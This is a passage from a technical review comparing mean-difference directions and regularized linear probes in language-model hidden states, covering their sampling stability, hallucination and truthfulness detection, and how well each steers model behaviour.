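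The last column gives the expected cosine between mean differences from two independent samples, converted from these scores by the same reasoning as above.

| Comparison | Score for pure noise | Reported score | Expected cosine between independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs that each drop a random 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Bootstrap sample against the full data | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
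| 150 of 500 pairs against all 500 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Braun's result holds up well because 0.86 is still high. The bootstrap study's threshold of 0.8 is much less strict than it sounds, but 0.44 is only a rough guide because the study's directions come from probes.

The remedy is to estimate the two directions from separate examples. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits its topics in half in twenty ways and compares the directions estimated from the two halves. For English text, agreement in the smaller of two models was 0.858 for the mean difference and 0.516 for a logistic probe with a fixed penalty, compared with 0.877 and 0.676 in the larger model. For Hausa, agreement in the smaller model was 0.708 for the mean difference and 0.298 for the probe. For Yoruba, both directions were close to useless in that model, with agreement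 of 0.105 and −0.016.

The gap between the mean difference and the probe is much wider here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Some of the disagreement may come from the change of topic rather than from sampling. The study also didn't tune the penalty or look for the layers where the probe is most stable, so a better probe might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the theory predicts no conflict

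Gao and colleagues explain the effect of λ with a simplified model. They assume that hidden states are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and that the probability of each label depends only on the state's coordinate along one true direction v. Any weight vector that a probe learns then has a component of length α along v and a remainder of length σ perpendicular to v. The remainder is noise. As with the noisy mean difference earlier, directions from two independent samples share only the component along v, which gives

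cosine with the true direction = α/√(α² + σ²)

cosine between two samples = α²/(α² + σ²)

The probe's score for a new state is α times the state's coordinate along v, plus σ times an independent noise term with the same variance as that coordinate. Multiplying the score by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, so accuracy also depends only on α/σ. The table shows how the three quantities rise together when the labels follow v without error.

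| α/σ | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 90% |

As n and d grow in a fixed proportion, α and σ converge to values that Gao and colleagues compute from three equations, given n/d, λ and how strongly v is linked to the labels. Since λ affects accuracy and stability only through α/σ, the λ that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

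The theory therefore explains why the tuned probe is both more accurate and more stable than the untuned one. It can't explain why the mean difference is the most stable direction but the least accurate on average, because that result requires unequal variances and the model assumes equal ones.

When variances are unequal, a concept direction can change greatly between samples with almost no loss of accuracy. Suppose that the class averages differ by 2 in the first coordinate, which has a variance of 1 within each class, and don't differ in the second. The best direction is (1, 0), with an AUROC of 0.921. Now suppose that one sample gives the direction (1, 1) and another gives (1, −1), so that the cosine between them is 0. If the second coordinate also has a variance of 1, both directions have an AUROC of only 0.841, and an accuracy check will reveal the error. If its variance is 0.01, both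 have an AUROC of 0.920, which is almost the same as that of the best direction.

Selecting the penalty for accuracy can therefore leave large errors in low-variance directions, where dividing by small eigenvalues produces the largest errors. The mean difference is stable because it avoids this division, but its scores include all the variation along high-variance directions, which makes it less accurate. Standardizing the coordinates doesn't remove the problem, because some combinations of correlated coordinates still have very low variance.

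Gao and colleagues tested part of the theory on real hidden states. For each of 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they varied the number of training examples and compared the probe's accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The median correlation was 0.90, but each correlation comes from only six sample sizes, and they report the best result over a range of penalties. They tested only the accuracy predictions, so the stability formula remains unconfirmed on real data.

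### Stability with more examples

Adding data makes both probes and mean differences more stable. In the 1/N result mentioned earlier, Wenkmann and Garreau keep the examples with the concept fixed and let the number N of random examples grow. For the mean difference, the result follows from averaging. Penalized logistic regression is harder because no simple formula gives the weights. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that its weights approach a limiting vector and that the remaining error is approximately normal, with a variance proportional to 1/N. The proof assumes, among other things, that the weights converge and that the random examples surround the average concept example.

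Changing λ changes the limiting vector and the size of the variance, but not the rate at which the variance falls. The experimental results are consistent with this, since regularization, layer choice and normalization mainly affected the constants.

The constants can matter a lot at realistic sample sizes. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance measured at one layer of an image network. According to these curves, raising N from 10 to 300 reduces the variance 21-fold for the mean difference, 7-fold for logistic regression and only 1.6-fold for a support vector machine, compared with 30-fold under an exact 1/N law. In their tests on tabular data, the mean difference also had the lowest variance for a given computing time. For uses that need a stable direction, such as steering, they recommend the mean difference with as many random examples as practical. They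 note that their analysis doesn't determine which method works best when the direction is used.

Their measure of variance leaves out the error from the concept examples, which stay the same in every run. Image concepts in one widely used collection have about 50 examples each. The earlier case had 4,000 dimensions, a variance of 1 in each and a true mean difference of squared length 16. With 50 concept examples and unlimited random ones, the noise would have a squared length of 4,000/50 = 80, so the cosine with the true direction would be 4/√96 = 0.41. Every run would still return the same vector, so the measured variance would be zero.

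A stable direction also doesn't guarantee stable conclusions. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the share of examples for which a step along the direction favours a class often kept varying even when N was large. This share depends only on the sign of each example's response, so if many responses are close to zero, tiny changes in the direction can change it by flipping their signs.

### How much a penalty helps at different sample sizes

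The number of examples per dimension largely determines how much accuracy depends on λ. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied the case with few training examples, roughly 0.8 to 4.5 per dimension. They recorded the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as the models read correct and hallucinated (fluent but false or unsupported) answers from three datasets. The table gives average AUROCs at the best layers and the gap between the classes in standard deviations. Converting AUROCs to gaps assumes Gaussian scores, which is only approximately true here.

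| Direction | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 | 1.4 |
| Discriminant direction with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 | 2.0 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 | 2.1 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on squares | 0.952 | 2.4 |

(Lee and colleagues report standardizing the data for every method. If so, their mean difference amounts to the independence rule on the original hidden states.)

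Shrinkage closes 73% of the AUROC gap between the mean difference and the best probe, or about 63% if the gap is measured in standard deviations. Lee and colleagues conclude that earlier, more elaborate detectors mostly made up for a badly estimated covariance matrix.

The best penalty was much heavier than the usual default. In the instruction-tuned models, raising λ from 1/n to 1,000/n increased the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 at the best layer and from 0.889 to 0.921 at the last layer. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the default penalty is too light.

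Preprocessing can undo the regularization. In one of their experiments, they whitened the hidden states, transforming them to have the same variance in every direction, before fitting the penalized probe. The AUROC fell to 0.790, lower than even the mean difference achieved. With a heavy penalty, the weights on whitened data convert back to Σ_h⁻¹Δμ, which has the direction of the unregularized discriminant, so the penalty no longer protects against small eigenvalues.

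Lee and colleagues also found that removing the mean difference from the hidden states reduces a probe to chance (0.499). By Belrose's theorem this would happen with any concept, so we learn little from it about hallucination in particular, although they take it as evidence that the signal is essentially a single shift.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, with 280 to 600 examples per dimension. They had three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then appended "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe has to detect whether the appended word matches the answer's correctness. They balanced the four combinations of correctness and appended word, so neither answer length nor the appended word alone predicts the label.

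Training on 1.22 million examples instead of 20,000 raised the test AUROC of the discriminant direction by 0.054 in a Llama model, where the best layer also changed, and by 0.033 in a Qwen model. With the full training set, shrinkage hardly mattered. The Ledoit–Wolf formula gave the shrinkage target a weight of less than 0.0001, and tuning that weight on validation data changed the AUROC by at most 0.010 on any test set.

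When Bhandari and colleagues applied heavy shrinkage by replacing the covariance matrix with its diagonal, validation AUROCs fell from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65 because of the bias a heavy penalty introduces. Lee and colleagues found that a heavy penalty helps. Theory predicts these opposite results for such different sample sizes, but the task and the models also differed, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

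Neither study measured how stable its directions were as λ changed.

### Stable directions that don't carry over

A high cosine between directions estimated from separate samples shows that the estimate is reproducible on that kind of data, but not that the direction represents the concept. When Lee and colleagues split the TruthfulQA dataset by question category, the mean differences from the two parts had an average cosine of 0.849. Between different datasets, the average was only 0.116. The TruthfulQA direction had a cosine of −0.095 with a direction computed from a Qwen model's own answers, and it detected errors in those answers with an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

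Lee and colleagues suggest that different datasets contain different kinds of hallucination, each with its own direction, and cite the high cosine between the two parts of TruthfulQA as support. But both parts share a format and a way of producing wrong answers, so a direction that represented those features would also have a high cosine. They acknowledge that they can't rule out such artefacts. The result on generated answers is the most worrying for steering, because steering acts on text as the model writes it.

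The most accurate probe on the original data isn't always the most accurate on other data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style text to detect whether medical answers were true. On clinical-style text, the mean-difference probe had an average AUROC 0.070 higher than a penalized logistic probe. The study attributes this gap to the penalty, which it says tied the logistic probe too closely to textbook language. That seems doubtful, since a heavier penalty generally makes a probe fit its training data less closely. The penalty may instead have been too light.

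The mean difference didn't reliably generalize better than the discriminant direction when Bhandari and colleagues tested both on two other question sets. In the Qwen model, the mean difference was almost useless on the original validation data (0.541) but reached 0.671 and 0.672 on the other sets, compared with 0.643 and 0.595 for the discriminant direction. In the other two models, the discriminant direction did better on both sets.

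They also found signs that confounds can inflate accuracy. In the Gemma model, a nonlinear probe that predicted correctness directly, without balanced labels, scored 0.769 on the original questions but only 0.654 on one of the other sets. The probe with balanced labels scored 0.759 and 0.745 on the same two sets. The two probes used different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

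### Steering success as scored by the probe

Gao and colleagues also steered a model along the tuned probe's direction and report a 100% success rate in all eight of their settings. They count a push as successful if the probe's own probability for the concept is then above 0.9999, or below 0.0001 when they steer away from the concept. Before each push, they use the probe's weights to calculate the length needed to reach that target. For example, a probability of 0.9999 requires a score of about 9.2. If the current score is −1 and the weight vector has length 2, the push must have length 10.2/2 = 5.1.

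The arithmetic therefore guarantees success, whatever the model writes. In one of the paper's examples, steering toward hate speech produced the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." The median push had a length of about 4 to 12, depending on the setting, but the longest was 249.

They acknowledge that reaching the probe's target doesn't guarantee good output, so they separately had a language model grade the text from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced it. They used 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random continuations each. Of these 300 cases, 160 had valid output under every method.

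| Measure | No steering | Gaussian concept subspace | Tuned probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the target sentiment | 1.74 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| Quality of the output | – | 7.88 | 7.91 |
| Naturalness | – | 7.89 | 7.93 |
| Overall success | 5.61 | 5.76 | 6.05 |

The Gaussian concept subspace, an earlier method, represents a concept by a distribution over directions instead of a single vector. In steering, the tuned probe had a larger effect than this method with no loss of quality, but it raised the strength of the target sentiment by only 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. The evaluation covers one concept and omits the untuned probe and the mean difference, so it can't show whether choosing λ for accuracy makes a direction better or worse for steering.

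## Where between the best probe and the mean difference does steering work best?

Steering tends to work best with a much heavier penalty than detection does. Sadeghi and Becker measured both along the whole regularized family in three language models, and in their main experiments the best penalty for steering was roughly 10 to 300 times the best one for detection. Earlier studies compared only a few fixed directions and mostly found that the mean difference Δμ steered better than a probe. However, they often applied the two directions at different strengths, so part of the mean difference's advantage may have come from stronger steering.

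### Earlier comparisons of fixed directions

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answer more truthfully. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They pushed the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than the whole hidden state. They chose the best strength separately for each direction. Their score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". They also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each push changed next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

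| Direction | Score | Side effect (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The mean difference gained 11.8 points and the probe 4.3, but the mean difference also had 4.5 times the side effect. For small pushes, the steering effect grows in proportion to the push's length, and the side effect grows with the square of the length. If that held here, a probe push with the same side effect as the mean difference would gain about 9 points, closing most of the gap. This probably overestimates the probe's gain, since Li and colleagues report that the mean difference held up better under strong pushes.

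Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) estimated directions from simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. They then asked Llama 2 models to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE, and measured how much of the gap between true and false statements closed after pushing along a direction. A value of 1 for false statements means the model labels them TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

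With directions estimated from the city statements, adding the mean difference to false statements closed 77% of the gap in the 13-billion-parameter model, while adding a logistic probe's direction closed 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%. The mean difference had a larger average effect than the probe across pushes toward truth and toward falsehood in seven of eight combinations of model and training data, although the two classified about equally well. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, closely reproduced one pair of the mean-difference results (0.88 and 0.98, against the original 0.85 and 0.97).

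However, Marks and Tegmark's rule for setting the length of each push put the probe at a disadvantage. They made each push just long enough for the probe to score the average false statement the same as the average true one. Along a unit vector w, that length is wᵀΔμ, which is the length of Δμ times the cosine between the two vectors. A probe with a cosine of 0.4 therefore gets a push 0.4 times as long as Δμ, and only 0.4 of that push lies along Δμ. If only the part along Δμ affected the answer, the probe would have 16% of the mean difference's effect, compared with 40% if both pushes were the same length.

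They also found that a direction can steer well without representing the concept. Using text that was neither true nor false, they computed the mean difference between likely and unlikely final words. This direction classified true statements worse than chance on some datasets, yet it closed 70% of the gap for false statements in the smaller model. They suggest that this happened because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones (the correlation was 0.95).

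*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) instead reflected each hidden state to the opposite side of the average along the probe's direction. The mean difference again affected the output most, though its effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where it was most robust as a probe. *Representation Engineering* (2023) mainly uses the first principal component of the differences between paired hidden states, and lists probes and mean differences as alternatives.

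In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the mean difference steered more than twice as well as an equally accurate probe. They also tested more directly how choosing a direction by how well it detects a concept affects steering. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to split hidden states into many candidate directions. They first picked a candidate for each concept by its existing text description, then picked again by AUROC on labelled examples. Picking by AUROC raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

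They also trained a single direction for detection and steering together. Its AUROC was 0.938, almost the same as the mean difference's, but its steering score was 0.543, compared with 0.239 for the mean difference. So the mean difference is far from the best single direction for steering.

### Measuring the whole family at one side effect

None of these studies tested directions between a probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker computed the family w_λ for 13 penalties from 0.001τ to 1,000τ and added Δμ as the end point. They used three models (Llama 8B, Qwen 9B and Gemma 12B), each at a layer a little before the middle.

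The truthfulness directions came from 2,944 true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and detection was tested on 2,938 answers to other questions. The steering effect was the change in the margin by which the true answer's log-likelihood exceeds that of the most likely false one. The sentiment directions came from 1,000 Yelp reviews and were tested on another 1,000. The steering prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

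They compared all the directions at the same side effect, measured as the average KL divergence of the next-token predictions on 200 sentences from Wikipedia. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated linearly in the square root of the divergence, because it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the push. For example, suppose a direction has an effect of 0.10 at a divergence of 0.0004 and an effect of 0.20 at 0.0016. The square roots of these divergences are 0.02 and 0.04. A divergence of 0.0009 has a square root of 0.03, which is halfway between them, so the interpolated effect is 0.15.

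The common side effect was the one Δμ produced with its strength fixed at a tenth of the hidden state's length in Llama and Qwen, and a hundredth in Gemma. It ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028, depending on the model and concept.

### Detection and steering peak at different penalties

The table shows which penalties worked best for each purpose. Where it gives a range, the penalties in that range performed within one standard error of the best. The last column compares the steering effect at λ = τ with that of Δμ.

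| Concept | Model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
| | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
| | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
| | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

The best AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.98. At Δμ, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89, while steering was at or fairly near its best. The two ranges don't overlap in any row, and steering always needs the heavier penalty.

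How well the best probe steers depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ has only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe has 99–111% of the mean difference's effect, but directions at heavier penalties steer even better.

The effects are modest. Steering along Δμ raised the truthfulness margin by 0.33 in Llama and 0.60 in Qwen. Because the margin is a difference of logarithms, these increases made the true answer about 1.4 and 1.8 times as likely, respectively, relative to the most likely false answer.

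The separation also held at other layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of six directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range for steering lay further toward Δμ than the best range for detection, though the ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was an early Llama layer where Δμ didn't steer truthfulness at all. The 60 results are not independent, since they come from three models and the same two datasets, but they make it unlikely that the main result is an accident of the chosen layer.

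The size of the effect did depend on depth. In Llama, the effect of Δμ on truthfulness fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28, even though a probe at layer 28 still had an AUROC of 0.937. Probe performance is therefore a poor guide to where to steer.

### A prediction from the cosine with the mean difference

Most of the shape of the steering curve follows from the assumption mentioned earlier, that only the part of a push along Δμ changes behaviour. If a_λ is the strength at which w_λ reaches the common side effect, the effect relative to that of Δμ should be

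S(λ)/S(Δμ) ≈ (a_λ/a_Δμ) · cos(w_λ, Δμ)

A direction at the probe end of the family has a low cosine with Δμ, between 0.25 and 0.46. It also disturbs neutral text less, but this allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong for the same side effect. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the predicted effect is 42% of Δμ's.

The formula also shows how an intermediate direction can steer better than Δμ. A heavy but finite penalty barely lowers the cosine but removes some of Δμ's components along high-variance directions. If those components cause much of the side effect, the allowed push grows by more than the cosine falls. The table compares predicted and measured effects, relative to Δμ.

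| Concept | Model | λ = τ, predicted | λ = τ, measured | λ = 100τ, predicted | λ = 100τ, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| | Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| | Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

The prediction requires the cosines, the side effects and one steering measurement, that of Δμ. Over all 14 directions, the predicted and measured curves correlate at 0.91 to 1.00, and the predicted peak is in about the right place in all six cases. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the predicted values are also close to the measured ones, except that directions at the probe end steer even less than predicted.

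For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the intermediate directions steer better than predicted, so some of the push perpendicular to Δμ must also change sentiment.

In Gemma, the prediction is too low throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's Δμ that neither separates the classes nor changes behaviour. For example, suppose Δμ is (1, 2) and only the first coordinate affects behaviour. The direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.45 with Δμ, so the formula predicts 45% of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ. The actual effect is 2.2 times that of the push along Δμ, because most of that push is along the second coordinate.

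Other measurements support this explanation. Gemma's mean difference hardly detects either concept, with AUROCs of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. A penalty of 100τ still lowers the cosine a great deal. Since a penalty that large can only suppress components whose variance isn't small compared with 100τ, the useless part of the mean difference must lie along directions with enormous variance.

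Further evidence comes from mapping directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps from one model's hidden states to another's, then mapped each model's mean difference into the others. Across all model pairs and both concepts, the mapped vectors kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own Δμ. Once mapped into Gemma, the sentiment mean differences from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own Δμ, but 72% and 70% of its effect. These vectors are almost perpendicular to Gemma's Δμ, so their effect would be surprising if most of Δμ's length mattered for sentiment.

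Gemma's mean difference steered, and at the common side effect it had the largest effect on sentiment after Llama's, but screening directions by AUROC would have discarded it. The cosine with Δμ isn't a safe substitute for AUROC, because in Gemma directions that steer well score poorly on it.

### Whether an intermediate direction beats the mean difference

The separation between detection and steering is more reliable than the exact position of the steering peak. To test whether an intermediate direction beats Δμ, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ for steering on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half. They had decided in advance to count a gain only if it was at least 10% and its 95% interval excluded zero.

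In the main experiments, sentiment passed this test in all three models, with gains of 27–56%, while truthfulness passed in none. Altering the texts or the steering method changed the result. The table shows the effect of the chosen direction relative to that of Δμ.

| Concept | Model | Main experiment | Matched texts | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
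| | Qwen | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| | Gemma | 1.07 | 1.87 | 1.17 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 1.31 | 1.03 | – |
| | Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 | – |
| | Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.62 |

In the main sentiment experiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts were much shorter and ended with a different phrase. When the researchers estimated the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain from intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The probe end also did much worse, with λ = τ giving 22–54% of the effect of Δμ, down from 76–100%. So the large gain for sentiment seems to have come mostly from estimating the mean difference on text unlike the steering prompts. A penalty can compensate for part of that mismatch, but estimating Δμ from text like the steering prompts removes most of the need for it.

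The 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma has a different cause. The intermediate direction looks good mainly because Δμ became weak, with its effect falling from 0.56 to 0.19 when the matched version dropped an instruction from the steering prompt. Even the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than Δμ here, so the mean difference isn't always a safe choice. Steering still worked best at a heavier penalty than detection did, as in all six matched comparisons.

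Rotation turns the hidden state toward the chosen direction without changing its length, and a gate limits the rotation depending on where the state already points. With rotation, the best penalty for steering was lower, between 3τ and 32τ, but still higher than the best penalty for detection in the four cases where rotation could reach the common side effect. The large gains over Δμ are hard to interpret because, in Llama and Qwen near λ = τ and 10τ, the gate opened roughly two to ten times as wide on the task texts as on the neutral sentences. Intermediate directions therefore rotated the state more on the task than the measured side effect suggests.

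The layer also matters. For sentiment, an intermediate direction passed the test in all 29 combinations of model and layer where Δμ had any steering effect. For truthfulness, one passed in 9 of 30, most of them in Qwen.

### How far the result extends

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at a very small common side effect. Li and colleagues accepted a KL divergence of 0.27 for their best push, roughly 100 to 200 times as much. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but people who steer in practice often push hard. When Sadeghi and Becker reread their curves at a quarter to four times the original side effect, the best direction for steering stayed at 3τ or heavier in all six cases, and Δμ itself was best in only one of these readings. Nobody has checked whether this holds for much stronger pushes.

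Two directions with the same side effect on neutral sentences may still disrupt the model by different amounts elsewhere. The measurement covers only one next-token prediction per sentence, so a direction could do well on it and still make a long answer incoherent or damage the model's performance on the task itself.

Because there were fewer examples than dimensions, the small-λ end of the family was not the discriminant direction, so the very weak steering there may be due more to the small sample than to a general weakness of discriminant directions. Other researchers probably can't reuse the location of the detection peak, near τ, because it should move with the sample size. The experiments cover only closed-form directions, so a logistic probe with a tuned penalty or a method that uses several directions at once might give different results.

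The truthfulness experiments used TruthfulQA both to estimate the directions and to test them, so an intermediate direction that seems to steer truthfulness better could just fit that dataset better.

### Changes in actual answers

The margin between two answers can change without changing which answer the model gives. For a third concept, whether the model can't answer a question, Sadeghi and Becker looked at generated answers. They asked each model 4,000 trivia questions, allowed it to reply "I don't know", and took one standard answer and five random samples per question. They steered along the mean difference between questions the model never answered correctly in those six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once.

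They called a wrong answer uncertain if none of the six sampled answers was correct and at most two repeated the wrong one. They called it confident if at least four repeated it. The table gives the percentage-point rise in "I don't know" replies at the same level of side effect.

| Steering direction and type of error | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
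| Best probe, uncertain errors | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Random direction, uncertain errors | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Mean difference, confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Here the best probe does almost as well as the mean difference in two of the three models. One likely reason is that cross-validation chose a heavier penalty for this concept, between 3τ and 32τ, so the probe was already closer to the mean difference. The advantage of the mean difference seems smaller in this test of behaviour than in the truthfulness margins, but one concept at one layer per model is too little evidence to be sure.

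The two directions can also be combined. One test used the probe to choose which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. For the same number of correct answers lost, this produced more "I don't know" replies to uncertain errors than steering every question did: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Among errors where at least one sample was correct, steering along the mean difference corrected 11% in Llama and 3% in each of the other models. A random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These groups contain only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences mean little, but they give no sign that steering helped the models answer correctly. This isn't a failure of the method, because the direction was meant to produce "I don't know" replies.

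### Seven directions that did not improve correctness

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to steer directly toward correct answers. The main model has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.758, whether it would answer a logic question correctly. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, so it wasn't only detecting hard questions.

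Using directions from older probes, Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a push: the probe's weights, a rescaled version of them, the gradient of a probe's score, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three small trained networks that compute a push. None consistently raised the share of correct answers. The probe's weights and the mean difference had a cosine of only 0.10, so those two methods tested very different directions.

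These tests were too small to rule out a useful effect. The first three kinds of weight-based and mean-difference pushes were tested on 6 tasks per condition. The largest test of generated answers that Kirin reports in detail used one of the trained networks on 12 tasks, with four answers each. It got 23 of 48 answers right, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 without steering. The pushes were also weak. Those along unit-length directions had a length of at most 0.02, compared with about 1 in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model, though these lengths aren't directly comparable because hidden states differ in scale between models. The rescaled probe direction pushed about 50 times harder and didn't work either.

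A somewhat larger experiment trained the model itself to associate a fixed direction with correct answers. On 90 new questions, adding the direction changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 5.0. The training also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points.

Kirin suggests that nothing in training had connected these directions to the outcome. Alternatively, correctness may be harder to steer than sentiment or willingness to answer. A probe can predict a wrong answer from signs of a mistake in the reasoning, but removing those signs may not fix the mistake. In the logic questions, the probe did best on pairs where the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, so it may have partly detected how early the answer came.

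When Li and colleagues used their TruthfulQA directions to steer a model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. But a concept with a good probe may have no direction that steers it, in which case changing λ won't help.

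## Which measurements predict whether a direction will steer before it is used?

Some concepts respond to steering much better than others, and several measurements on the hidden states predict fairly well which concepts will respond to steering along the mean difference Δμ. These measurements are much less useful for comparing directions for the same concept, which choosing λ requires.

### Agreement between pairs

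When a dataset consists of matched pairs, each pair has its own difference vector, and Δμ is the average of these vectors. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and Δμ. If we pair the toy examples in the order listed earlier, every difference is (3, 1) and the agreement is 1. If we instead pair (6, 5) with (1, 0), (6, 3) with (1, 2), (4, 3) with (3, 2) and (4, 1) with (3, 4), the differences are (5, 5), (5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −3). Their average is still (3, 1), but the agreement falls to 0.70, so the measure is meaningful only when the examples are paired in a meaningful way.

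Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed agreement for 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours such as the preference for quick rewards. They steered a Llama 2 chat model by adding Δμ at layer 13, and measured the steering effect as the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Steering moved the model's preference the wrong way for about a third of all prompts, and for between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer wrong-way prompts.

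Braun later reported that both relationships are statistically significant as rank correlations. He also found that a typical pair difference was about twice as long as Δμ in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with Δμ equals the length of Δμ divided by that length. These ratios therefore correspond to an average cosine of about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

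When pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel, so Δμ is shorter and adding it gives a weaker push. Some of the correlation with effect size may therefore come from the length of the push rather than the quality of the direction. The share of prompts steered the wrong way is better evidence, because the length of a small push doesn't change the sign of its effect.

Agreement between pairs also failed to predict which of several directions for the same behaviour would steer best. Braun estimated each direction from seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The cosines between the resulting directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Adding instructions or examples raised the agreement between pairs, but no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others. One likely reason is that every pair then contains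 the same contrast between two instructions, which raises agreement whether or not the contrast has much to do with the behaviour.

### Separation along the mean-difference line

Braun and his colleagues also projected the hidden states onto the line through the two class averages and measured the gap between the classes in standard deviations, which is the earlier gap g measured along Δμ. In the toy data, g is 2.4 along Δμ and 3.6 along the discriminant direction. Datasets with a larger gap along Δμ had larger steering effects and fewer wrong-way prompts. They also had higher directional agreement, so the two predictors overlap.

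In the later work, Braun also measured the gap along the discriminant direction and along a logistic probe's weights. Only the gap along the probe's weights correlated significantly with the gap along Δμ. In one poorly steerable dataset, the classes overlapped along Δμ but not along the discriminant direction. This suggests that a dataset can be easy to classify but hard to steer.

The suggestion is probably right, but this is weak evidence for it. Braun fitted the trained directions to the same 1,000 hidden states that he then projected onto them. With fewer states than dimensions, we should expect perfect separation, so the lack of overlap is no evidence about the behaviour. With 36 datasets, a correlation also has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so he could have missed a modest relationship. His correlations don't fully support his conclusion that separation predicts reliable steering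 whichever direction one projects onto.

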